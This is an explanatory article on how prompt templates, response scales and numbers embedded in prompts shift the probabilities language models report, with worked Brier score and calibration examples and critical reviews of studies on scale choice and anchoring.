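# How output templates and prompt scaffolds distort probabilities reported by language models

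## What does it mean for a template to distort a probability?

A language model is a program that continues text, and people now ask it for probabilities, such as the chance that a bill will pass or that an answer it has just given is correct. The prompt usually contains more than the question. It may set a scale from 0 to 100, show an example answer, list possible outcomes with a blank beside each, or prescribe steps of reasoning to complete first. The output template is the part of the prompt that sets the form of the answer, and the prompt scaffold is the set of instructions for intermediate steps. The elicitation protocol is the whole procedure for obtaining the number: the wording, the template, the scaffold, how many times the model runs, and the rule for reading a probability out of its reply.

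None of these choices affects whether the bill will pass, so if the reported probability changes with them, the change needs explaining. Saying what has gone wrong takes care, because no template-free probability is available for comparison and the change may make the number more accurate.

### How a model writes down a number

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token ("greedy" decoding) or a random one weighted by those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A model produces the answer "70%" in the same way. The 70% is a stated probability, while the probabilities computed at each step are token probabilities. If the token "70" had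 a probability of 0.4, that was the chance of "70" coming next in the text, not an estimate of anything in the world.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that stops the reply just after "0." in a confidence field and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. It then averages the digits' values, weighted by those probabilities, counting a 7 as 0.75 and so on. Someone who reads only the finished reply sees one digit and none of the probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from text that includes the template, so anything in the template can change them.

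The study of stated probabilities in their own right starts with *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The paper argued that token probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings, so a model could be sure of a claim and still give each of twenty paraphrases a low probability. Lin and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The training set had about 10,000 additions, subtractions and similar problems, each labelled with GPT-3's own success rate on problems of that type. The test problems were of other types. On questions with several right answers, the stated probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.337 for the probability of the word "True" placed after it. On multiplication and division,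 the stated probabilities had a higher error than the other two measures (0.155 against 0.104 and 0.117) and did no better than one constant guess (0.153). The trained model also seemed to write only percentages it had met in training, an early example of stated probabilities clustering on a few values.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude often stated better probabilities than those obtained by repeatedly sampling their answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested mostly small models, whose stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same items. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated and token confidence were about equally good in English, but stated confidence was clearly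 worse in African languages. Because a model can do well on one signal and badly on the other, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to specify which signal each evaluation tests.

A token probability changes with the context, so it can't serve as the undistorted original. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. They conclude that no context is a neutral baseline.

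A model's stated confidence reflects more than the token probability of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it rated its own answers to trivia questions. The confidence signal formed at the line break straight after the answer, before any request for a rating, and the model retrieved it later, at the colon where the rating begins. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with only about 10% for the answer's token probabilities. The template may also affect how the signal reaches the rating. With a minimal numeric prompt, cutting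 the link from the line break to the colon changed up to a fifth of the ratings. With a long prompt full of confidence categories, the same cut had no effect, and Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the hundred or so template tokens in between carried the signal. These experiments measured confidence in an answer the model had already written. A forecast often has no such answer, so the mechanism may not fully carry over. It also remains unsettled which internal quantity counts as the model's belief. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal signal of accuracy and the one behind the stated number lie in almost perpendicular directions.

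### One question under four prompts

A forecaster could ask a model "Will the European Central Bank lower its deposit rate at its next meeting?" in any of these ways.

| Prompt | Text after the question | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "What is the probability?" | Nothing |
| Scale | "Answer with a whole number from 0 to 100." | A unit and a smallest step |
| JSON | "Reply in exactly this form: {"probability": 0.65}" | A strict format and an example number |
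| Scenarios | "Give a probability for each: cut of 0.25 points; larger cut; no change; increase." | Slots that somebody else chose |

The event is the same in every row. The whole-number scale cannot express a chance of 0.3%. The example in the JSON template (JSON is a notation that other programs can read) has to contain some value. The 0.65 used there is unrelated to the European Central Bank, but it is part of the text from which the model computes its next token. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem early. When they showed GPT-3 a fixed set of worked examples, it tended to mimic the most recent one, so they had to draw fresh examples for every question.

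The scenario list has a subtler effect. Two of its four slots are cuts, so a model that split probability equally among the slots would put 50% on a cut. If the two slots were merged into one, an equal split would put 33% on a cut. A scaffold would add a further influence, such as an instruction to start from how often the bank has cut rates before and adjust from there.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

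To tell whether a template makes forecasts worse, we need a way to score them. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half.

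The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau. His version summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2; the usual version today is half that. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, then averages the gap between mean forecast and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by bin size.

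Suppose a model forecasts ten events. It gives 90% to five of them, and four happen. It gives 20% to the other five, and one happens. In the 90% group, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the four events that happened and 0.81 for the one that did not, for a total of 0.85. In the 20% group, it is 0.64 for the event that happened and 0.04 for each of the four that did not, for a total of 0.80. The Brier score is the average over all ten events, 1.65 divided by 10, or 0.165. For ECE, the 90% group is off by 0.10 because 80% of its events happened, and the 20% group is exact, so the weighted average is 0.05.

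A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows where the 0.165 comes from. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between each stated value and how often the events happened when that value was stated, averaged over forecasts. Despite its name, it measures error, so zero is best. Here it is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.005. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, also averaged over forecasts, which is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165, as before.

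Now let three other templates produce different numbers for the same ten events.

| Stated for the two groups | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 0.165 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% for everything | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The template that produces 60% and 40% pulls the forecasts towards 50%. This makes them clearly worse, but they still contain the same information because the two groups remain distinct, so a correction fitted on past outcomes could repair them. The template that yields 50% for everything destroys that information and still gets a perfect ECE, a case Tian and colleagues also warn about. According to Zhu and Ebert's guide to checking weather forecasts, statistical correction can in principle always repair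 reliability, but it can never improve resolution.

Real forecasts have less resolution than these invented ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search or background material. For Claude Opus, on events after its training data ended, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. The model's knowledge of the individual questions lowered its score by 0.034, and miscalibration cancelled about a third of that improvement.

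### What a shift costs

Let p be the best available estimate for an event, and q the number that the model reports. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the model reports. Reporting q instead of the best estimate p adds only (q − p)² to the expected score, so the Brier score rewards honest reporting. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

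If 70% was the best estimate, a template that lowers the forecast to 60% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so a ten-point shift on every question would matter about as much as the difference between the best and worst of them. The formula understates distortions for rare events. Moving a 2% risk to 10% adds just 0.0064, though it makes the risk look five times as large, which may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to act on it.

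The derivation also shows that a shift helps when it brings the reported probability closer to the one the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 80% and the model would otherwise have reported 90%, a template that lowers the answer to 75% reduces the expected penalty from 0.01 to 0.0025.

### Two tests for distortion

"Distortion" can therefore mean two things, and each needs its own test.

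The *invariance test* checks whether the answer changes when only the form of the request changes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) ran an early version on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rewording forecasting questions and taking the largest difference between any two of the resulting probabilities. Some difference will appear even without rewording, because decoding is often random. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard the model. A sound design samples many forecasts under each version of the prompt and compares the distributions, as *Fake Date Tests* (2026) does for economic forecasts under real and false dates. It is harder to ensure that *only* the form changes. For example, a scenario list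 that mentions a larger rate cut is evidence that somebody thinks one is possible, so a model that changes its forecast after seeing the list is arguably responding to new information.

The *accuracy test* is whether the change makes forecasts worse, judged against outcomes or a computable correct answer. With two fair dice, the chance of a total of seven is 1/6, so the error (q − p)² is known for every reply. The drawback is that a model may calculate the answer instead of using judgment. With real events, p is unknown, and the test needs many of them. When Li and colleagues compared two versions of Claude Opus on 1,501 questions, the newer one scored 0.009 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. A template that moved every forecast five percentage points away from the best estimate would add 0.0025 to the error, which could easily go undetected with an interval that wide. The interval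 should be narrower for two templates on one model, because their errors should be more similar than those of two models, but studies with a few dozen questions provide very little evidence about accuracy either way.

A model's result on one test doesn't determine its result on the other. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the invariance test, but its answers carry no information about outcomes. Conversely, a different form of request can change a model's probabilities and improve them. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, instead of one, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Most of the gain was in calibration, since the Brier scores were close (0.214 and 0.209) once they had rescaled both sets of probabilities to fit the data. But the same change raised GPT-4's ECE on trivia questions from 0.024 to 0.041.

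Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent probabilities also tended to forecast more accurately, as measured by Brier score, with correlations above 0.9 for some consistency checks. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to logically related questions until the answers agreed. This made it more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but no more accurate.

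## Does the response scale change the number a model reports?

Most requests for a probability set a scale from 0 to 100. Using a different scale may change the probability a model reports, even though 14 out of 20 and 70 out of 100 are equal. "14" and "70" are different tokens, and they appear in different contexts and with different frequency in the model's training text. A new scale changes which tokens are likely answers, and it also requires the model to convert its estimate into the new units.

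Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models to see whether the scale changes the reported number: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, two LLaMA-4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Using greedy decoding, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects; 1,319 mathematics word problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number on a scale from "no confidence at all" to "absolute certainty". Only the numbers at the two ends of the scale changed between conditions. The ratings measure confidence in an answer the model has just written, which is narrower than a forecast.

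### Where the answers pile up

On the 0 to 100 scale, the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's answers. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions, GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and both LLaMA-4 models most often wrote 90. High accuracy doesn't explain these high numbers, since Gemini was right 79% of the time when it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it wrote 95.

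Between 89% and 97% of the answers were multiples of five. To test whether the scale caused this, Dai and Wang tried ranges with unusual endpoints. On 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, multiples of five still made up 69% to 83% of answers. On 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, they made up 58% to 68%. Between 9% and 21% of the answers on that scale fell clearly outside the permitted range.

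Models also tend to give round numbers when the number isn't a probability. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. The prompt didn't ask for round figures, but 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, compared with 20% if all whole numbers were equally likely. Requiring a web search first lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for the older GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of a fault, because round figures are a sensible convention for a portfolio, but it suggests that models tend to write round percentages in general.

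Rounding to the nearest five percentage points moves a probability by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. It hurts accuracy more when answers cluster on two or three values, because events with different chances get the same number and the forecasts lose resolution.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often numbers occur in training text. As evidence, they report the token probabilities of two of the models at the point where the confidence begins. On the 0 to 100 scale, more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidates was on multiples of five, and this share rose and fell with the share of round answers. But greedy decoding always writes the most probable token, so the two shares would almost have to move together, whatever caused the clustering. The training-frequency explanation is plausible but still untested.

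Answers about events cluster in a different place, away from the middle of the scale. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, drew 210 short inferences from COPA, an older test of common-sense reasoning. One is that somebody pumped air into a bicycle tyre, given that the tyre was flat. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each inference was on a slider from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) rated each one 30 times. The people's ratings peaked at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many ratings in between. The models rarely gave middle values, though GPT-5 gave them more often than the others did.

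The models had received the same guide to dividing up the scale as the people, so a missing explanation of the numbers can't account for the gap. In a follow-up on 30 of the inferences, raising the reasoning effort never produced a statistically significant change in a model's median. The study can't show whether the people or the models were right, because these inferences have no known correct probability, and the people disagreed on the ones with median ratings near the middle of the scale. Kamath and colleagues also used only one scale, and another might have produced more answers near the middle.

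### The case for a scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang's best-known recommendation is to replace 0 to 100 with 0 to 20. It rests on a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how well people tell two things apart. Pick a cut-off and call every confidence above it "high". Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence, and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Convert each share to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it, and subtract:

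meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F).

If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones come with high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. If the shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero, and confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang then divide meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to measure how well the model does the task, and call the ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 would mean that the confidence reflects all the information the model has.

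They rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as high only if it was strictly above the cut-off, for which they used two values, 0.9 and 0.95. The table shows which answers count as high under that rule, next to the ratio they report, averaged over the six models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B.

| Scale | Mean ratio | High at 0.9 | High at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
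| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 19, 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

All seven models did better on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. The gain was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for the larger LLaMA-4 model. It stayed the same size when Dai and Wang raised the sampling temperature (which makes decoding more random). For GPT-5.2, it also remained when they changed the role prompt and when they swapped the meanings of the scale's two ends.

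The cut-offs make some of these comparisons unfair. GPT-5.2's most common answer, 95, counts as high with a cut-off of 0.9 but low with one of 0.95. LLaMA-4's most common answer, 90, is never high. On the 0 to 10 scale, a 9 is always low, and a model that would have written 95 must round to 9 or 10. The choice of cut-off can change meta-d′ a lot. Suppose that 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are given a confidence of 95 or above, and that 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones are given exactly 100. Meta-d′ is then 0.78 if 95 counts as high, but 0.44 if only 100 does. Dai and Wang report one meta-d′ per scale and don't say which cut-off they used for it.

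Moving the lower end of the scale makes the problem worse. When the range was 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and the smaller Qwen3 model's from 0.62 to 0.43. On that range an answer must exceed 96 to pass the 0.9 cut-off, so a model that keeps writing 95 drops from high to low. The range also caused real failures that don't depend on the cut-off. The central 90% of the smaller Qwen3 model's answers covered only 3.1% of the range, little more than one point out of 40, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. A milder cut, to 20 to 100, changed little. Shortening the scale to 0 to 97 lowered every model's ratio by 0.02, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is a strong anchor. But this moves the 0.9 cut-off to 87.3, so LLaMA-4's usual 90 would switch from low to high.

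The comparison between 0 to 20 and 0 to 100 is cleaner because the 21 points of the shorter scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five on the longer one, with 19 standing for 95 and 18 for 90. A model that answers in multiples of five and translates them would get the same score on both scales. The scores differed, so the models must have done something else. On MMLU, 61.3% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0 to 20 scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, while on the 0 to 100 scale, 95 alone accounted for 41% of its answers. GPT-5.2 apparently still favored multiples of five on the shorter scale, which changed some of its reported probabilities from 90% or 95% to 75% or 100%.

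It is harder to say whether the scale change made confidence more informative, because both parts of the ratio, meta-d′ and d′, depend on the confidence ratings. In the usual experiments, d′ comes from the answers to the task alone. In Dai and Wang's formulas, each is a difference between the z-scores of right and wrong answers above a confidence cut-off, and the cut-off for d′ is what they call the model's own decision criterion. If the two cut-offs happened to coincide, the ratio would be 1 however uninformative the confidence was. The scale change can also raise the ratio by lowering d′. For the larger LLaMA-4 model, the published figures imply a d′ of about 2.01 on the 0 to 100 scale and 1.94 on the 0 to 20 scale, although its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Because d′ fell, the ratio rose by 9% while meta-d′ rose by 5%.

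The gain in calibration also depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of equal width on MMLU, switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale cut GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The same change in binning shrank LLaMA-4's improvement from 0.033 to 0.003. AUROC would be the natural way to compare the scales because it needs neither bins nor a cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

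Some of those AUROC figures can't be right. On MMLU, Gemini wrote 100 for 66.1% of questions and was right on 83% of them, against 82% over all questions. A score of 100 therefore carried almost no information about correctness, and no other answer could rank above it. Even if the remaining third of the scores had separated right from wrong perfectly, the AUROC would be about 0.58. The same calculation gives at most 0.64 on either of the other datasets, yet Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79. The figures for the smaller Qwen3 model are inconsistent in the same way, with a ceiling of 0.71 and a reported 0.74. Other work, including the GPT-3 experiments by Lin and colleagues, supports the clustering, but the evidence for the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale comes only from these tables and needs independent replication.

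### Scales tested against a correct answer

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared response scales on probability puzzles with computable answers. Some were stories that required Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how reliable the evidence for it is. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, a person with a positive test has a 50% chance of having it. The other puzzles asked for a weighted average over two groups.

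In an exploratory round, five models answered on scales from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100, with decimals allowed. Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and measured their average distance from the correct percentage.

| Model | Bayes, 0 to 13 | Bayes, 0 to 100 | Average, 0 to 13 | Average, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 15.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
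| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 21.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.4 | 32.9 | 14.4 | 10.7 |

On the weighted averages, every model did best with 0 to 100. Results on the Bayes stories were mixed, and Qwen3 8B did much worse with 0 to 100. Copying may explain this, since 44% of its answers on that scale matched a percentage from the story, such as the test's hit rate. Copying the 90% from the example above gives an answer 40 points away from the correct one, and it is much harder to copy a 90 onto a scale that ends at 13.

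In a second, preregistered experiment (suite P1), Jhang tested whether an unfamiliar scale would reduce error by keeping models from copying numbers out of the problem. Four models solved 16 Bayes problems without extended reasoning, on scales ending at 13, 15 and 100. When the problems gave percentages, the share of replies containing one of those percentages fell from 31.25% on the 0 to 100 scale to 0.8% and 1.6% on the shorter scales, but the average error rose by 6.8 points on both. When the problems gave frequencies, the average error rose by 8.2 points on the scale ending at 13 and by 11.5 points on the one ending at 15.

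So the unfamiliar scales removed the visible copying and made the answers worse. They may not have removed much else. Jhang also counted how many answers, once converted back to percentages, landed close to a figure from the problem, and found no detectable change. In the frequency version, the smallest number in any problem was 22, so copying it onto a scale that ended at 13 or 15 was impossible to begin with. (Numbers can also pull an answer towards them without appearing in it, which is a separate effect.)

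The coarseness of the scale can't explain the extra error either. Even if the models wrote only whole numbers, one step on a scale of 13 is 7.7 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest step would shift an answer by at most 3.8 points. The measured error rose by 6.8 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 9.2. Jhang leaves the explanation open, but the likelier cause is the need to convert probabilities to the scale. A model that has arrived at 64% must multiply by 13 and write 8.32, and the models in this experiment had little or no room to write out that calculation.

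The results for the reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, fit the conversion explanation. It was off by less than half a point on average on all five scales. Reasoning seems to make the scale irrelevant for problems that a model can calculate, but this may not hold for questions that call for judgment, such as whether a bill will pass. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Jhang ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in another part of the project, but asked them for probabilities only on the 0 to 100 scale.

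### Better ranking with worse numbers

The two sets of experiments don't strictly contradict each other. Dai and Wang mainly measure whether a model gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones, while Jhang measures how far the model's reported probability is from the correct one. A change of scale can improve a model's result on one measure and worsen it on the other.

In a hypothetical example, three events have true chances of 55%, 62% and 70%. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model writes 70, a number it overuses, for all three. The average error is 7.7 percentage points, but the answers don't distinguish the events. On a scale from 0 to 13, where it doesn't overuse any number, it writes 10, 11 and 12, which convert to 77%, 85% and 92%. These answers rank the events correctly, but the average error nearly triples to 22 points.

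Which result is better depends on how the numbers will be used. The second set is better for someone who only needs to know which of many cases to inspect first. It is also better for someone with enough past outcomes to fit a correction, because a correction can't separate identical values. The first set is better for someone who reads a single number and acts on it. No experiment here has measured both ranking and closeness to a known probability on the same answers, so this only explains how the two findings could both hold. The first finding may not hold, given the doubts about Dai and Wang's figures.

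Neither study tested how the scale affects reports of rare events. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 20, each step is 5 percentage points, so a model that puts a risk at 1% must report it as either 0% or 5%. Allowing decimals solves this in principle, though a model that clusters on round numbers may not use them. Averaging several separate calls can also produce values between the whole numbers.

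### Grades and words

People also use language models to grade text, and there the evidence favors yet another scale, 0 to 5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group scores consistently higher, even if both rank the items in the same order. Agreement was highest on 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

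This is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5. The best scale was 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0 to 10 for judging chatbot replies, and it also varied between models. The students' scores depended on the scale too, and they agreed with each other least on 0 to 10, so part of the difference may come from the students. The more useful result is that, after rescaling, each model's scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly for moral choices (0.96 on average) but much less for the quality of chatbot replies (0.74). The scale seems to matter most when the criteria are vague, as they are in many forecasting questions.

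Dai and Wang compared models' confidence with the correctness of their answers, and 0 to 5 was the worst scale for every model. They allowed only whole numbers, which left six possible ratings. With fractions allowed, a scale from 0 to 5 can distinguish as many levels of confidence as any other.

Probability words are the coarsest scale in common use. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the results with an older summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model also uses the words this way in its own answers, its "unlikely" means a higher chance than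 a human reader will assume, and its warning about a risk will sound milder than its estimate.

They also measured how much a number changes when a model converts it to a word and then, in a separate call, converts the word back to a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four small models, the average difference was 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points they would have missed by if they had answered 50 every time.

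Only part of that loss comes from having few words. If a model's words map back to k different numbers, spaced as well as possible, each number covers 100/k points and the average error is a quarter of that, or 25/k. GPT-5.5's words mapped back to 15 different numbers, so its unavoidable error was 1.7 points. The other 2.8 points came from using the words unevenly or inconsistently. GPT-5.4 had only 9 different numbers but did almost as well, because it nearly always chose the same word for the same number. The small models had between 8 and 12, so more words would have helped them little.

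## Do numbers already in the prompt pull the answer towards them?

A prompt that asks for a probability usually contains other numbers. Some belong to the problem, and small models sometimes copy these into their answers, as the Bayes puzzles showed. Others come with the template, such as an example answer or a default value. Psychologists call a number that pulls an answer towards itself an anchor. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel stop on 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

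### Four kinds of number

Whether a number in the prompt should move the answer depends on the number's role. Here are four possible roles in a question about whether the European Central Bank will cut rates.

| Kind of number | Example | Should the forecast move? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant figure | "A slot machine stopped on 80." | No |
| Example value | "Reply in this form: {"probability": 0.65}" | No |
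| Prefilled default | A probability field that already contains 50 | Only if somebody had a reason to choose 50 |
| Informative figure | "Traders put the chance of a cut at 60%." | Yes |

Following a market price can be rational. Suppose a model's own estimate is 40% and is typically off by 10 percentage points, while the market price is 60% and is typically off by 5. If the two errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. The price then gets 80% of the weight, and the forecast is 56%. Ignoring the price would make the model look stable, but the error in its own estimate would add 0.01 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.002 for the combination.

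These kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. If someone asks "Is it higher or lower than 2,500?" without saying where the 2,500 came from, a sensible listener may take it as a hint, because people rarely pick such figures at random.

### The anchoring index

To compare experiments, we need a measure of the pull. Jhang gives each model the same question with a high and a low number, and computes

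anchoring index = ln(answer after high number ÷ answer after low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number).

Suppose the correct answer is 100, and a model answers 110 when the prompt contains 150 and 95 when it contains 66.7. The index is ln(110/95) ÷ ln(150/66.7), which is 0.147 ÷ 0.811, or 0.18. An index of 0 means the two answers are the same, and an index of 1 means they differ by the same factor as the two numbers in the prompts.

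An older version of the index uses plain differences instead of logarithms. In this example it is (110 − 95) ÷ (150 − 66.7), which is also 0.18. The logarithmic version suits quantities such as lengths or populations, where an answer can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The plain version is better for probabilities, because the logarithmic one changes depending on whether the question asks for the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. If the numbers in the prompt are 10% and 90% and the answers are 50% and 60%, the logarithmic index is 0.08. When the same percentages are restated as chances that the event won't happen, it is 0.10. The plain index is 0.125 in both cases.

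Either version measures only how far the answers moved. The right value is 0 for a slot machine but 0.8 for the market price above.

### Numbers that carry no information

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel experiment on six small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The questions asked for percentages, such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo computed the token probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, rather than reading a single reply. For the median model, this average was 7.17 points higher after a 65 than after a 10, an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the original experiment. The answers tended to move in the same direction with other pairs of numbers, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. But the study used only five questions, and the size of the effect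 varied a lot between models. Llama 2 7B's answers occasionally moved away from the number.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on a larger set of questions called SynAnchors. In 60 of the questions, the model first says whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimates it. The other 40 begin with an unrelated statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." Most models answered each version 100 times. Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if the difference is statistically significant and large, which means a plain anchoring index above 0.4 for the comparison questions and an average change of more than 20% for the unrelated statements.

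| Model | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored after an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% |

The stronger models were much better at ignoring unrelated numbers, but only a little better at ignoring the figure in a comparison. We would expect this if they use the comparison figure as a hint, which isn't obviously a mistake.

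These percentages probably overstate how often a stray number matters. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models didn't know the answers to and that brought out the effect. Their measure for unrelated numbers also counts any change in the answer, even away from the number, and their index for the comparisons ignores the sign. A model whose answers shift for some other reason, such as an odd sentence about slot machines, would count as anchored.

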